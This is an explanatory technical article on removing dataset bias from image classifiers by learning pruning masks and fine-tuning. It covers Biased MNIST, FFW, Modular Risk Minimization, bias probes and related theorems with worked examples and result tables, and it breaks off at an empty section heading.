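# Can dataset bias be removed by pruning the weights that carry it and fine-tuning the rest?

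## What would it mean to prune a dataset bias out of a network?

Dataset bias is a correlation between the label and an irrelevant attribute that holds in the training data but not where people use the model. For instance, many photographs of frogs show swamps, so a classifier can get most frogs right by recognising the swamp, and then miss a frog in a desert. Pruning means deleting some of a trained network's weights, and engineers have mostly used it to make networks smaller and reduce the computation they need. Several research groups have proposed using it to remove bias too. If particular weights carry this bias, one could delete them, train the remaining weights a little longer, and keep a network that recognises frogs.

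The standard toy case is Biased MNIST, which Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*. They gave each of the ten digits in MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, its own background colour. A training image receives its digit's colour with probability ρ and one of the other nine colours otherwise. At ρ = 0.99, about 59,400 of the 60,000 training images have their digit's colour and about 600 have a different one.

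In this example, the background colour is the bias attribute. Images that follow the rule are called bias-aligned, and those that break it are called bias-conflicting. The bias ratio, ρ, is the share of aligned images. Some papers report the share of conflicting images instead, so their "1%" corresponds to ρ = 0.99. With ten colours, ρ = 0.1 means no bias, because every colour is equally likely for every digit.

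### Why ordinary training learns the colour

Training adjusts the weights to lower the average error over the training images, and a rule that uses only colour is right on 99% of them. Colour is also very easy to detect. Bahng and colleagues trained a network whose filters cover a single pixel, too small to detect a stroke. It did as well as a full-sized network on test images coloured by the training rule, but scored 10%, which is chance, on randomly coloured ones. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) attributes the preference for colour to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn the simplest rule that fits.

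For a network to learn a dataset bias, the misleading cue must be easier to learn than the task, as well as correlated with the answer. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) used a similar set of coloured digits with 99% of the images aligned. A network trained to name the digit reached 50.34% accuracy on a test set in which digit and colour were independent, against 96.41% for one trained on data without the correlation. When the roles were reversed, so that colour was the answer and digit shape the misleading cue, accuracy was 99.97%, against 100% without the correlation. The correlation was equally strong in both cases, but colour was easier to learn than digit shape.

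The order of learning fits this account. Nam and colleagues saw the error on aligned images drop quickly towards zero, while the error on conflicting images rose at first and fell only later. In *Debiasing surgeon* (2024), Nahon, De Moura Matos and colleagues found that a network trained on Biased MNIST at ρ = 0.99 fits the colour rule within a sixtieth of one pass through the data. It shows no sign of having learned the digits until the first pass is complete.

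The network therefore learns shape late, provided the training data contain enough exceptions. In Bahng and colleagues' experiments, the vanilla model (the full network, trained normally on the biased data) classified 89.1% of randomly coloured digits correctly at ρ = 0.99. Its accuracy fell to 72.1% at 0.995, 33.4% at 0.997 and 10.4% at 0.999, where some 60 conflicting images were left. This matters for pruning because deleting weights can expose an ability the network already has, but there is nothing to expose if training never produced a usable digit detector.

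### Deleting weights with a mask

Pruning multiplies a network's weights $w$ by a mask $m$, a matching list of ones and zeros. The pruned network, called a subnetwork, computes $f(x;\, m \odot w)$, where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights, while structured pruning removes whole neurons or filters, which is coarser but speeds up the network on ordinary hardware. Sparsity is the percentage of parameters removed.

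Magnitude pruning, a common way to shrink a network, deletes the weights with the smallest absolute values. It does little against the colour shortcut. Nahon and colleagues applied it to a vanilla model trained at ρ = 0.99. After they removed 90% of the parameters, a small classifier could still identify the background colour from the network's internal representation 98.30% of the time. Digit accuracy fell as sparsity rose. De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, likewise found no sparsity at which magnitude pruning beat the vanilla model on unbiased test images.

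Debiasing methods therefore train the mask. They freeze the weights, attach an adjustable score to each switch, and let gradient descent move the scores; a switch stays on if its score ends up above a threshold. The choice of loss is then critical, because the ordinary loss on the biased data favours keeping the weights that read colour. The usual remedy is a reweighted loss, in which the rare conflicting samples count for more. With $C$ classes and as many colours, De Moura Matos and colleagues use the weights

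$$r_{\text{aligned}} = \frac{1}{C\rho}, \qquad r_{\text{conflicting}} = \frac{C-1}{C(1-\rho)}.$$

For ten digits at ρ = 0.99, these weights are about 0.101 and 90, so one conflicting image counts as much as 891 aligned ones. The 600 conflicting images then carry nine tenths of the total weight, the share they would have if the colours were random. All of this assumes that a person or an algorithm can identify the conflicting images.

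Fine-tuning means training the surviving weights further with the mask held fixed. It can use the original biased data or balanced data, and an ordinary loss or a reweighted one. De Moura Matos and colleagues fine-tune on the biased set with the reweighted loss. Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning*, also give the conflicting samples extra weight at this stage, and add a term that pulls together the representations of aligned and conflicting samples from the same class. Fine-tuning of this kind is itself a debiasing method, so an improvement after pruning and fine-tuning may not come from the pruning.

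The pruning literature also uses "bias" for a different problem. Pruning a network to make it smaller can raise the error much more on some classes or groups, often the rare or difficult ones, than on others. This extra error is compression harm. Compression harm and heavy reliance on a shortcut can each occur without the other.

### Knowledge distillation

Some researchers add a further ingredient. Knowledge distillation trains a student network to match the outputs or features of a teacher network. In the version that matches outputs, the network's raw scores $z_i$ for the classes first pass through a softmax with a temperature $T$:

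$$p_i(z;T) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

Suppose the teacher sees a handwritten 7 and, to keep the sum short, scores only three candidates: 5 for "7", 2 for "1" and 0 for "4". At $T = 1$ the probabilities are about 95%, 5% and 1%. At $T = 4$ they soften to 57%, 27% and 16%, and the student now gets a much clearer signal that this 7 looks somewhat like a 1. The standard loss combines the true label $y$ with these softened targets:

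$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, \mathrm{CE}\big(y,\, p(z^{s};1)\big) + (1-\alpha)\, T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z^{t};T)\,\|\,p(z^{s};T)\big).$$

Here $z^s$ and $z^t$ are the student's and the teacher's scores, CE is the cross-entropy with the label, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (zero when the two distributions coincide), and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. *KDExplainer* (2021) gives this form without the factor $T^2$. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) introduced the factor because the gradients from the softened targets shrink as $1/T^2$, so without it, changing the temperature $T$ would also change the balance. No part of the loss refers to a bias attribute, so a student can copy a teacher's colour shortcut as readily as its knowledge of digits.

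### How to tell whether the bias is gone

Average accuracy on data like the training data is close to useless for judging whether a bias has been removed, because the shortcut works on that data. Researchers use three other measures. Unbiased accuracy is accuracy on a test set in which the label and the bias attribute are independent. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the groups formed by each combination of label and attribute. Bias-probe accuracy is the accuracy of a small classifier, the probe, trained to predict the attribute from the network's internal representation. If the attribute is one of ten equally common colours, chance accuracy is 10%.

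Average, worst-group and unbiased accuracy can differ widely. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a standard image classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where 95% of the birds stood against the matching background. Average test accuracy was 97.3%, but worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The average was still high because they weighted each group by its share of the skewed training data, where the rare groups barely count. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which hair colour correlates with perceived gender, Park and colleagues report that standard models score 97.80% on average and 47.02% on the worst group, while De Moura Matos and colleagues report an unbiased accuracy of 76.5%. These three CelebA figures are compatible because they measure different kinds of accuracy.

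A network can also improve on one measure while getting worse on another. Nahon and colleagues tested their pruning method on Multi-Color MNIST, where the left and right background colours of each digit both correlate with the label.

| Multi-Color MNIST | Probe, left colour | Probe, right colour | Worst group | Unbiased accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla model | 96.38 | 64.7 | 7.68 | 58.9 |
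| Pruned network | 20.27 | 16.55 | 34.57 | 36.37 |

Pruning removed most of the colour information, as measured by the probes, and the worst group's accuracy rose more than fourfold. But the pruned network classifies barely a third of the digits correctly in any group, so its accuracy is similar across groups mainly because it is low in all of them. Similarly, when Nahon and colleagues turned the penalty on colour information up to its highest setting on Biased MNIST, probe accuracy fell to 10.61%, practically chance, but digit accuracy also fell, to 23.31%.

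Probe accuracy has to be interpreted carefully because encoding an attribute is different from using it. At ρ = 0.99 on Biased MNIST, the probe read the colour from Nahon and colleagues' vanilla model with 98.45% accuracy, so nearly all the colour information was available to the final layer. Yet the model's unbiased accuracy was 88.46%, which means most of its answers were right when the colour was misleading or uninformative. De Moura Matos and colleagues define bias by use, calling a network biased if, on unbiased test data, its predictions $\hat{Y}$ share a different amount of information with the attribute $B$ than the true labels do. Colour and digit are independent on such data, so the shared information $I(\hat{Y},B)$ should be zero for an unbiased network.

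The link between the two notions is an inequality. If $\hat{B}$ is the probe's guess at the colour, then

$$I(\hat{B},B) - I(\hat{Y},B) = H(B \mid \hat{Y}) - H(B \mid \hat{B}),$$

where $H(B \mid \cdot)$ is the uncertainty that remains about the colour. A perfect probe leaves no uncertainty, the last term vanishes, and the information the probe extracts is then an upper limit on what the predictions can contain. With an imperfect probe the guarantee goes, as De Moura Matos and colleagues acknowledge. A low probe score might mean that the colour has gone, or that the probe was too weak or too briefly trained to find it. A high score shows that the colour is there to be used, and leaves open whether the network uses it.

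### The benchmarks

Six data sets recur in this literature, five of images and one, CivilComments, of online comments.

| Benchmark | Task | Bias attribute | Skew in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased MNIST | Name the digit | Background colour | ρ from 0.99 to 0.999 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Name the object | Type of image corruption, such as fog or motion blur | ρ from 0.95 to 0.995 |
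| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Perceived gender | 1,387 blond men among 162,770 faces |
| Multi-Color MNIST | Name the digit | Left and right background colours | ρ of 0.99 (left) and 0.95 (right) |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | ρ = 0.95; 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 images |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of a sensitive attribute, such as gender | Natural correlation in the comments |

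Scores from different papers can be hard to compare even when they use the same benchmark. At ρ = 0.997 on Biased MNIST, the unbiased accuracy of the vanilla model, which has no debiasing, is 33.4% in Bahng and colleagues' paper, 46.04% in Nahon and colleagues' and 66.1% in De Moura Matos and colleagues', although all three describe the same architecture of four convolutional layers. Bahng and colleagues' debiasing method, ReBias, nearly doubled accuracy in their original paper, from 33.4% to 64.2%, but De Moura Matos and colleagues list it at 65.8%, slightly below their own vanilla model. A method's gain over the vanilla model trained in the same paper is usually safer evidence than its rank in a table of scores copied from elsewhere.

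### What is in dispute

Nahon and colleagues describe the disagreement in their survey of related work and call the discussion "still open". They cite two papers in support of pruning the weights tied to spurious attributes, combined with some fine-tuning. *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?* (2021), by Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues, introduced a method called Modular Risk Minimization, and *REST* (2023), by Zhao and colleagues, covers reweighted sparse training. They cite *Simon Says* (2021), by Blakeney, Huish and colleagues, for counter-arguments, and *Self-Distilled Pruning of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), by O'Neill, Dutta and Assem, as suggesting the need for a corrective distillation term.

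The amount of evidence needed depends on what "removing the bias" means. The modest claim is that the pruned network is less biased than the vanilla model. De Moura Matos and colleagues provide enough evidence for that claim on Corrupted CIFAR-10 at ρ = 0.995, where pruning and fine-tuning raised unbiased accuracy from 22.03% to 34.18%.

To count as unbiased on a benchmark, a network should come close to the accuracy that the same architecture reaches when trained on data without the correlation, and it should do about equally well on every group. The pruned network falls short of this on Corrupted CIFAR-10, where Nam and colleagues' networks scored more than 40 points higher, at about 80%, when the training data had no such correlation. Their set-up was not identical, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The result was better on Biased MNIST at ρ = 0.99, where De Moura Matos and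 colleagues' fine-tuned subnetwork reached 98.1%.

The strongest claim is that the attribute no longer affects the network's answers, even if the data distribution changes or the network is trained further. A good benchmark score cannot establish this. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that the worst-group accuracy of PDE, a debiasing method that does very well on the usual test, fell by about 34.7% when the make-up of the rare group changed. Similarly, the unbiased test set of Biased MNIST shuffles the ten training colours among the digits, so a network could classify every test image correctly and still misclassify digits in an eleventh colour.

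## Does a biased network already contain an unbiased subnetwork?

Pruning can remove a shortcut and leave a useful network only if the remaining weights can do the task without the shortcut. Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) reported in *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?* that even a network that relies on a spurious correlation contains unbiased subnetworks. Nahon and colleagues later extracted subnetworks from conventionally trained models without changing any of the remaining weights, and the best of these classified about 98% of randomly coloured digits correctly. Both groups used data without the correlation to find their subnetworks, so it is unclear how much of the ability was already in the network and how much came from the search.

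### Why deleting weights might be enough

Zhang and colleagues begin with a linear classifier whose label and features are all binary. One feature carries all the information about the label, and many others merely correlate with the label in the training data. When there are enough of these spurious features, a sparse classifier does about as well as an ordinary one on data like the training data, and better on data without the correlation.

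Suppose there are 100 spurious features, each of which matches the label 90% of the time in training, and one feature that always matches it. A classifier that weights all 101 equally is almost never wrong on the training data. On data where the 100 features are random, it is right only about 54% of the time, because the one reliable feature rarely decides the outcome. Deleting the 100 spurious weights brings accuracy to 100% on both kinds of data without retraining. No mask could do this if the classifier had given the reliable feature zero weight.

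### Functional modular probing

In a deep network nobody can read off which weights belong to which feature, so Zhang and colleagues used a search technique of the kind that Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, had developed to find the weights responsible for a particular function. As usual in mask training, only the scores change. The switch for a weight with score $\theta_i$ is on with probability $\sigma(\theta_i) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta_i})$. Gradient descent cannot pass through a hard on/off choice, so the method replaces it with a soft one,

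$$s_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta_i + \epsilon_i}{T}\right),$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is random noise from a logistic distribution and $T$ is a temperature. At a low temperature nearly every $s_i$ is close to 0 or 1, yet a small change in the score still changes the loss slightly. This is the Gumbel-sigmoid trick. In the form in which Park and colleagues restate it, the search minimises

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\, f(x;\, m \odot w)\big) + \lambda \sum_i |\theta_i|,$$

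where the mask $m$ is a random draw based on the scores and the second term is there to make the mask sparse.

The data used to learn the mask determine which function the search selects for. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on FullColoredMNIST, a ten-digit set with misleading colours, until it relied on colour. They then learned the mask on data with the same distribution as the out-of-domain test, where colour does not predict the digit. The resulting subnetwork recognised digits, which they took as evidence that the biased network had contained it. They ran the analysis on networks trained in the ordinary way and on networks trained with three methods meant to resist spurious correlations.

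Using test-like data this way is reasonable if the aim is to learn how well a network could perform with the best mask. *A Win-win Deal* (2022) included out-of-distribution data in mask training for the language model BERT and described this as exploring an upper bound.

### Modular Risk Minimization

Zhang and colleagues also made a claim about the network's wiring, as distinct from its trained weights. Under the original lottery ticket hypothesis, a large network contains small subnetworks that reach about the full network's accuracy when trained alone from their original starting weights. Zhang and colleagues proposed a functional version, in which the full network contains a subnetwork whose structure gives it better accuracy on data without the correlation.

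Their method for finding one, Modular Risk Minimization (MRM), has three steps:

1. Train the full network.
2. Learn a sparse mask over its weights.
3. Reset the surviving weights to their values before training, and train them again.

After the reset, only the pattern of connections remains from what the full network learned. If the retrained subnetwork ignores colour, that pattern must favour shape, but this does not prove that the biased network's trained weights could already recognise shapes. Only the probing experiment provides evidence on that. In further tests, Zhang and colleagues examined how much the starting weights mattered, and found that the learned structure did not depend on how they had paired colours with digits.

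In *SFP*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023) used MRM as a baseline for their own pruning method. They trained on two sets of images. The backgrounds followed the rule in 80% of one set and 60% of the other, and were random in the rest. The test images had random backgrounds. For the hardest data set, which has real scenes behind the objects, they raised these shares to 90% and 70%. The last column gives the accuracy of a network trained on unbiased data.

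| Test accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | MRM | Unbiased training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 62.20 | 80.95 | 94.04 |
| Objects on coloured backgrounds | 59.19 | 60.65 | 75.78 |
| Objects in real scenes | 27.4 | 26.74 | 45.51 |

On digits, MRM closed nearly three fifths of the gap between ordinary training and training on unbiased data. On objects, it closed less than a tenth of the gap with coloured backgrounds and none of it with real scenes. Results were similarly mixed when MRM was combined with other robust training methods. It raised the digit accuracy of invariant risk minimization, which looks for features that predict the label equally well in several training sets, from 77.96% to 89.32%. But it lowered the accuracy of Group DRO, which trains on the worst-off group, from 31.31% to 29.38% on objects in real scenes. Even the digit result comes from a fairly mild bias,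 since more than a quarter of those training images went against the bias, compared with one in a hundred on Biased MNIST at ρ = 0.99.

Accounts of MRM differ on whether it needs unbiased data. Wang and colleagues describe its search as guided by fully exposed out-of-domain data, and Park and colleagues say that it requires enough genuine bias-conflicting samples. Zhang and colleagues, however, use extra information about the test domain only in a variant of the second step, which they call the oracle. The disagreement affects how practical MRM is but has less bearing on the claim that an unbiased subnetwork exists, since the probing experiment did use unbiased data.

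### Finding Fantastic Weights

Nahon and colleagues asked this question directly about trained weights. Their method, Finding Fantastic Weights (FFW), starts from a vanilla model and never resets or fine-tunes its weights. They divide the model into an encoder, which turns an image into an internal representation, and a task classifier, which turns that representation into an answer. They apply the pruning mask to the encoder.

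Masking weights throughout the encoder could stop the colour before it mixes with the shape. Switching off the neurons in the representation that carry the colour would be simpler, but Nahon and colleagues expect this to fail in most cases. Nothing requires a network to keep colour and shape in separate neurons, so both may be spread over all the neurons there.

Every weight $w_i$ gets a gating parameter $m_i$, and the network uses the gated weight

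$$\hat{w}_i = \begin{cases} w_i & \text{if } m_i \geq 0,\\[2pt] 2\,\sigma(m_i/\tau)\, w_i & \text{if } m_i < 0, \end{cases}$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature. A weight with a positive gate is untouched. With $m_i = -0.5$, the weight keeps 76% of its value at $\tau = 1$, 24% at $\tau = 1/4$ and less than 0.1% at $\tau = 1/16$. Lowering the temperature thus turns a gentle reduction into a deletion, while training can still change its mind early on. The gates start where they leave the network's output unchanged. In the structured version, the same factor multiplies a neuron's whole output.

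To measure how much colour gets through, Nahon and colleagues use a probe with as many parameters as the task classifier, whose own training does not alter the encoder. The gates then minimise

$$J = \mathcal{L}(y,\hat{y}) + \gamma\, I(b,\hat{b}),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the task, $I(b,\hat{b})$ is the mutual information between the true colour and the probe's output, estimated on each batch, and $\gamma$ sets the price of leaking colour. Making the probe as inaccurate as possible would not do. A probe that always named the next colour in a list would score 0% and still reveal the colour perfectly.

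Training alternates between the probe and the gates until validation accuracy stops improving. The temperature then halves and the process repeats until the network performs as well with softened gates as with fully closed ones.

FFW learns the mask on data in which label and attribute are independent, and the objective itself helps explain why. With $N$ digits and as many colours, the label and the colour share

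$$I(Y,B) = \log_2 N + \rho\log_2\rho + (1-\rho)\log_2\frac{1-\rho}{N-1}$$

bits of information. At ρ = 0.99 and $N = 10$ this comes to 3.21 bits out of a possible 3.32. On such data, even an encoder that registered only the digit's shape would let the probe guess the colour almost every time, so the second term of $J$ would punish correct answers. At ρ = 0.1 the shared information is zero, and a network can satisfy both terms at once.

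For Biased MNIST, Nahon and colleagues therefore made a second set of 60,000 digits with random colours and used 36,000 of them (60%) to learn the mask. They used the rest for validation and testing. They used 6,000 unbiased images each for Corrupted CIFAR-10 and Multi-Color MNIST, and only 437 for CelebA.

### What FFW extracted

On Biased MNIST the subnetworks were far better than the vanilla models, except at the strongest bias.

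| ρ | Vanilla model | FFW | FFW, structured | Probe, vanilla | Probe, FFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 88.46 | 97.79 | 97.63 | 98.45 | 15.74 |
| 0.995 | 74.23 | 97.30 | 96.68 | 99.75 | 17.14 |
| 0.997 | 46.04 | 89.36 | 92.46 | 99.96 | 27.84 |
| 0.999 | 10.02 | 22.29 | 19.91 | 100.0 | 23.13 |

The first three columns of results give unbiased accuracy, and the last two give the probe's accuracy at predicting the colour. FFW removed between 36% and 47% of the parameters in these runs. The result at ρ = 0.997 is the most striking, because the vanilla model misclassified more than half the test digits but a subset of its weights classified about nine in ten correctly.

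At ρ = 0.999 the extraction failed. Nahon and colleagues attribute this to the vanilla model having been trained on too few exceptions to learn what a digit looks like apart from its colour. But BCon+BBal, a debiasing method that trains the weights themselves, reached 94.0% at the same bias ratio in published results they list for comparison, so the exceptions were still useful. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) reports that MRM also fails when the shortcut is right on every training image, and concludes that the network then contains no unbiased subnetwork.

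The probe scores come from runs with $\gamma = 10$. At ρ = 0.99, raising γ from 2 to 10 lowered probe accuracy from 21.49% to 15.74% and digit accuracy from 98.17% to 97.79%. The weakest penalty gave the highest digit accuracy, which is not surprising because the task loss on randomly coloured digits already discourages the use of colour. The reported settings run from 2 to 200 and exclude zero, so it is hard to tell how much the mutual-information term adds to accuracy.

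The effect was also large on Corrupted CIFAR-10 at ρ = 0.995, where unbiased accuracy rose from 20.50% to 51.57% and the probe's accuracy at identifying the corruption fell from 89.67% to 10.03%, which is chance. FFW did this by deleting only about 7% of the weights, mostly in the first few layers. Nahon and colleagues suggest that a corruption such as blur is easy to remove in the early layers because it is a simple filter over the image.

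In the paper's comparison with other debiasing methods, FFW scored about 17 points higher than the next best, uLA, which scored 34.39%. But FFW had 6,000 unbiased images, whereas such methods normally learn from the biased training set. FFW also led only at the strongest bias. At ρ = 0.95, uLA reached 74.49% and structured FFW 60.97%.

On CelebA, accuracy at recognising blond hair rose from 80.42% to 87.08%, and the probe's accuracy on perceived gender fell from 72.22% to 50%, which is chance. Two of the listed methods recognised blond hair more accurately, at about 91%. Nahon and colleagues also tested FFW on recognising glasses, a task for which the vanilla model had not encoded gender at all. FFW still deleted 46.58% of the parameters, and accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. High sparsity therefore doesn't show how much bias a network had, because FFW also deletes many weights that have little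 effect on anything.

On Multi-Color MNIST, the subnetwork fell well short of the one claimed to exist. Average accuracy dropped from 58.9% to 36.37%. Accuracy on digits where both colours are misleading rose from 7.68% to 35.85%, higher than any other method in the comparison, but accuracy on digits where both colours agree with the label dropped from 100% to 34.57%.

### Does removing a bias have to cost accuracy?

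Nahon and colleagues argue that we should expect some loss of accuracy when the task itself depends on the attribute. Colour is irrelevant to whether a digit is a 7, but it helps show whether a banana is ripe. A network that could no longer use colour would be worse at judging ripeness, even if the training photographs had greatly exaggerated the link between the two.

They express this with two quantities. The model's biasedness, φ, runs from 0 for a model that makes no use of the attribute to 1 for one that relies on it completely. The task's biasedness, $K_{\text{bia}}$, is the degree to which solving the task really requires the attribute. The error from losing the attribute is then

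$$\varepsilon_{\text{bia}} = K_{\text{bia}}\,(1-\varphi).$$

If $K_{\text{bia}} = 0.3$, removing the attribute entirely adds an error of 30%, and removing half the reliance on it adds 15%. If $K_{\text{bia}} = 0$, removing it adds no error. These error rates are then used to calculate how much information the predictions share with the true labels. For ten classes at ρ = 0.9, less reliance on the attribute improves predictions when $K_{\text{bia}}$ is low and worsens them when it is high.

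The qualitative point is sound, but the formula assumes the loss of accuracy rather than deriving it. It also explains the losses in the paper's own experiments poorly. The background colours in Multi-Color MNIST were added to the digit images, and shape alone determines the label, so $K_{\text{bia}}$ should be about zero and removing the colours should not reduce accuracy. The same holds for Biased MNIST, yet accuracy collapsed there at the highest γ. More likely, some weights serve both colour and shape, so deleting them to block the colour also damages the digit detector. In that case, the accuracy lost to debiasing depends on how the network happens to store its features, and could differ greatly between networks for the same task.

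### Is learning a mask just another way of training?

There is a serious objection to saying that FFW or functional modular probing found something that was already there. A network with $n$ weights has $2^n$ subnetworks, and choosing among them by gradient descent on labelled examples is a form of training, even if no weight changes its value. Masks learned over random, untrained weights can reach high accuracy on image classification.

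Suppose a task requires a connection of strength 0.5, and the network has four parallel connections with random strengths 0.9, −0.4, 0.3 and −0.8. Keeping the first two and deleting the others gives 0.5. A wide network offers many such combinations at every point, so a mask can turn untrained weights into a digit detector. If "contains an unbiased subnetwork" means only that some mask yields one, the claim is probably true of any large enough network, and we learn little from it about biased training.

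The more interesting claim is that the network learned about shapes during vanilla training, and that the mask uncovers this knowledge. The results across bias ratios are good evidence for it. At each ratio, FFW learned its mask from 36,000 randomly coloured digits, about 32,400 of which broke the colour rule, and applied it to the same architecture. Only the vanilla model differed. If all the learning had happened during mask training, accuracy should have been similar at every ratio, but it fell from 97.79% at ρ = 0.99 to 22.29% at ρ = 0.999.

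Nahon and colleagues' experiment with training time also shows that the mask depends heavily on what the weights have already learned. At ρ = 0.99, they stopped vanilla training at various stages and ran FFW on each unfinished model. When they stopped before the end of the first pass through the data, they could not extract a subnetwork that recognised digits. After ten passes, the vanilla model was only 16.68% accurate, and FFW raised this to 46.39% on average, with wide variation between three runs. Subnetworks came close to the result from full training only when the vanilla model had trained for longer.

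A good subnetwork may have existed even at the early stages where FFW failed to find one. The first test came after ten batches, when the weights were still close to their random starting values, and masks over random weights can work well in other settings. FFW's search is probably more limited than the ones used there, because it keeps the task classifier frozen. Any subnetwork must produce a representation that this classifier can use, and after ten batches the classifier has learned only about colours. The experiment therefore shows that FFW needs a well-trained network, but not that an unbiased subnetwork appears only late in training.

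Structured pruning gives another reason to think that the network already had the knowledge before pruning. A structured mask keeps or removes whole filters, and each filter in the Biased MNIST network covers seven by seven pixels and so has at least 49 weights. The structured mask therefore has far fewer ways to assemble something new than the unstructured mask, yet it did about as well, and slightly better at ρ = 0.997. The CelebA mask is also hard to explain as training from scratch, because 437 images are very few for a network with millions of weights.

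For CelebA and Corrupted CIFAR-10, however, the knowledge may not have come from the biased data. Nahon and colleagues started both vanilla models from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, so the models had features for recognising objects before they saw any biased examples. The subnetwork that reached 51.57% may consist largely of ImageNet features that survived biased training. That would still be useful to know, since many practical models start from pre-trained ones, but it would not show that networks learn unbiased features from biased data. The Biased MNIST results do not have this problem.

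Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*, are more pessimistic about searching for a subnetwork after training. They prove that a linear model trained with invariant risk minimization can bring its training objective to zero while ignoring every reliable feature, if the spurious and random features outnumber the training samples. Pruning such a model can only select among spurious and random features, so they recommend limiting the number of active weights from the start. The proof shows that training can end this way, but not that it usually does. On Biased MNIST, the vanilla models at ρ = 0.997 and below had evidently learned a lot about shape.

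A fairer test of FFW would compare its mask with other ways of using the same unbiased images, such as fine-tuning the whole vanilla model, retraining only its task classifier, or training a new network from scratch. Nahon and colleagues compare FFW with other debiasing methods and with magnitude pruning, but not with these alternatives. On Biased MNIST the mask would probably have little advantage, because 36,000 randomly coloured digits are enough to train a good digit classifier directly. De Moura Matos and colleagues accept that FFW shows unbiased subnetworks can exist, but call its reliance on an unbiased version of the data set impractical.

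## Can the spurious weights be found from biased data alone?

Several groups have tried to learn the mask from the biased training set alone, without the unbiased images that FFW needed. The ordinary training loss is a poor guide to which weights to prune, because keeping the spurious ones usually lowers it. Methods that first find the bias-conflicting samples and count them more heavily in the loss do much better, but they work less well when those samples are very few or hard to identify.

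### Why the training loss is a poor guide

Suppose a linear classifier has six features, each equal to +1 or −1, and the label is also +1 or −1. One true feature always matches the label and has weight 1. The other five features are spurious and have weight 0.4 each. Each spurious feature matches the label 90% of the time in training and 50% of the time in testing, independently of the others. The classifier predicts the sign of the weighted sum, so it is wrong whenever at least four spurious features differ from the label. This happens for about 0.05% of training samples and 18.75% of test samples.

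Deleting the true weight raises training error only to about 0.9%, but test error becomes 50%, the level of chance. Deleting the five spurious weights brings both errors to zero. The best and worst of these masks therefore differ by less than one percentage point in training error.

Mask training minimises cross-entropy, which also depends on how confident the classifier is. Cross-entropy is the average of $\log(1+e^{-ys})$ over the examples, where $y$ is the label and $s$ is the weighted sum.

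| Weights kept | Training error | Test error | Training cross-entropy | Test cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.05% | 18.75% | 0.083 | 0.389 |
| Five spurious | 0.9% | 50% | 0.207 | 0.786 |
| True one only | 0% | 0% | 0.313 | 0.313 |

The ideal mask has the highest loss of the three on the training data, because the spurious weights push most training samples further towards the right answer, and a mask that removes them cannot enlarge the true weight to compensate. The same loss ranks the masks correctly on the test data, where the spurious features are random.

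The sparsity term in mask training can help. In this example, a penalty of 0.1 for each weight kept would make the ideal mask score best. But a penalty of 0.03 would leave four of the five spurious weights in place, and there is no way to tell from the biased data which penalty is right.

### Two theorems on the gap

Park and colleagues analysed a classifier of this kind with any number of spurious features. Their mask is random and keeps the true weight with probability $\pi_0$ and the $i$-th spurious weight with probability $\pi_i$. The ratio $\alpha_i$ is the spurious weight divided by the true weight, 0.4 in the example, and $p$ is the probability that a spurious feature matches the label. The first theorem gives an upper bound on the training error,

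$$2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\big(\pi_0 + (2p-1)\sum_i \alpha_i \pi_i\big)^2}{1+4\sum_i \alpha_i^2}\right),$$

and one on the test error, where $p = 1/2$:

$$2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\pi_0^2}{1+4\sum_i \alpha_i^2}\right).$$

Both bounds follow from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often a sum of independent, bounded terms can fall far below its average. Keeping more spurious weights lowers the training bound but not the test bound, which does not contain $\pi_i$.

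The second theorem changes the training data. A share $\phi$ of the distribution (unrelated to the biasedness φ of the previous section) now has spurious features that contradict the label. The factor $2p-1$ in the training bound becomes $2p(1-\phi)-1$, which is zero when

$$\phi = 1 - \frac{1}{2p}.$$

At this mixture weight, each spurious feature matches the label exactly half the time, and the training bound equals the test bound. The weight is about 0.44 for $p = 0.9$ and about 0.49 for $p = 0.99$. So when the bias is strong, added counterexamples must make up nearly half of the training distribution.

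The theorems compare upper bounds on the error, which can be far from the actual errors. With all six weights of the example, the training bound is 8%, while the actual training error is 0.05%. The test bound is 124%, which is uninformative because no error can exceed 100%. It stays at 124% after the five spurious weights are removed, although the test error is then zero. The theorems therefore do not prove that a mask learned on biased data must fail, or that removing spurious weights helps. They do show an incentive to keep those weights, but the cross-entropies above show it more directly.

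Park and colleagues also studied how large the spurious weights become during ordinary training. With unlimited data and an exponential loss, the true weight keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of training time, while each spurious weight levels off at $\tfrac12\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, or 1.1 for $p = 0.9$. The ratio $\alpha_i$ of the spurious weight to the true one therefore tends to zero, but so slowly that reducing it from 0.4 to 0.1 would take thousands of times as much training. In a simulation with 15 spurious features, the average ratio rose to about 1 as $p$ approached 0.99, so pruning by size could not have distinguished the spurious weights from the true one.

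### When the conflicting samples are labelled

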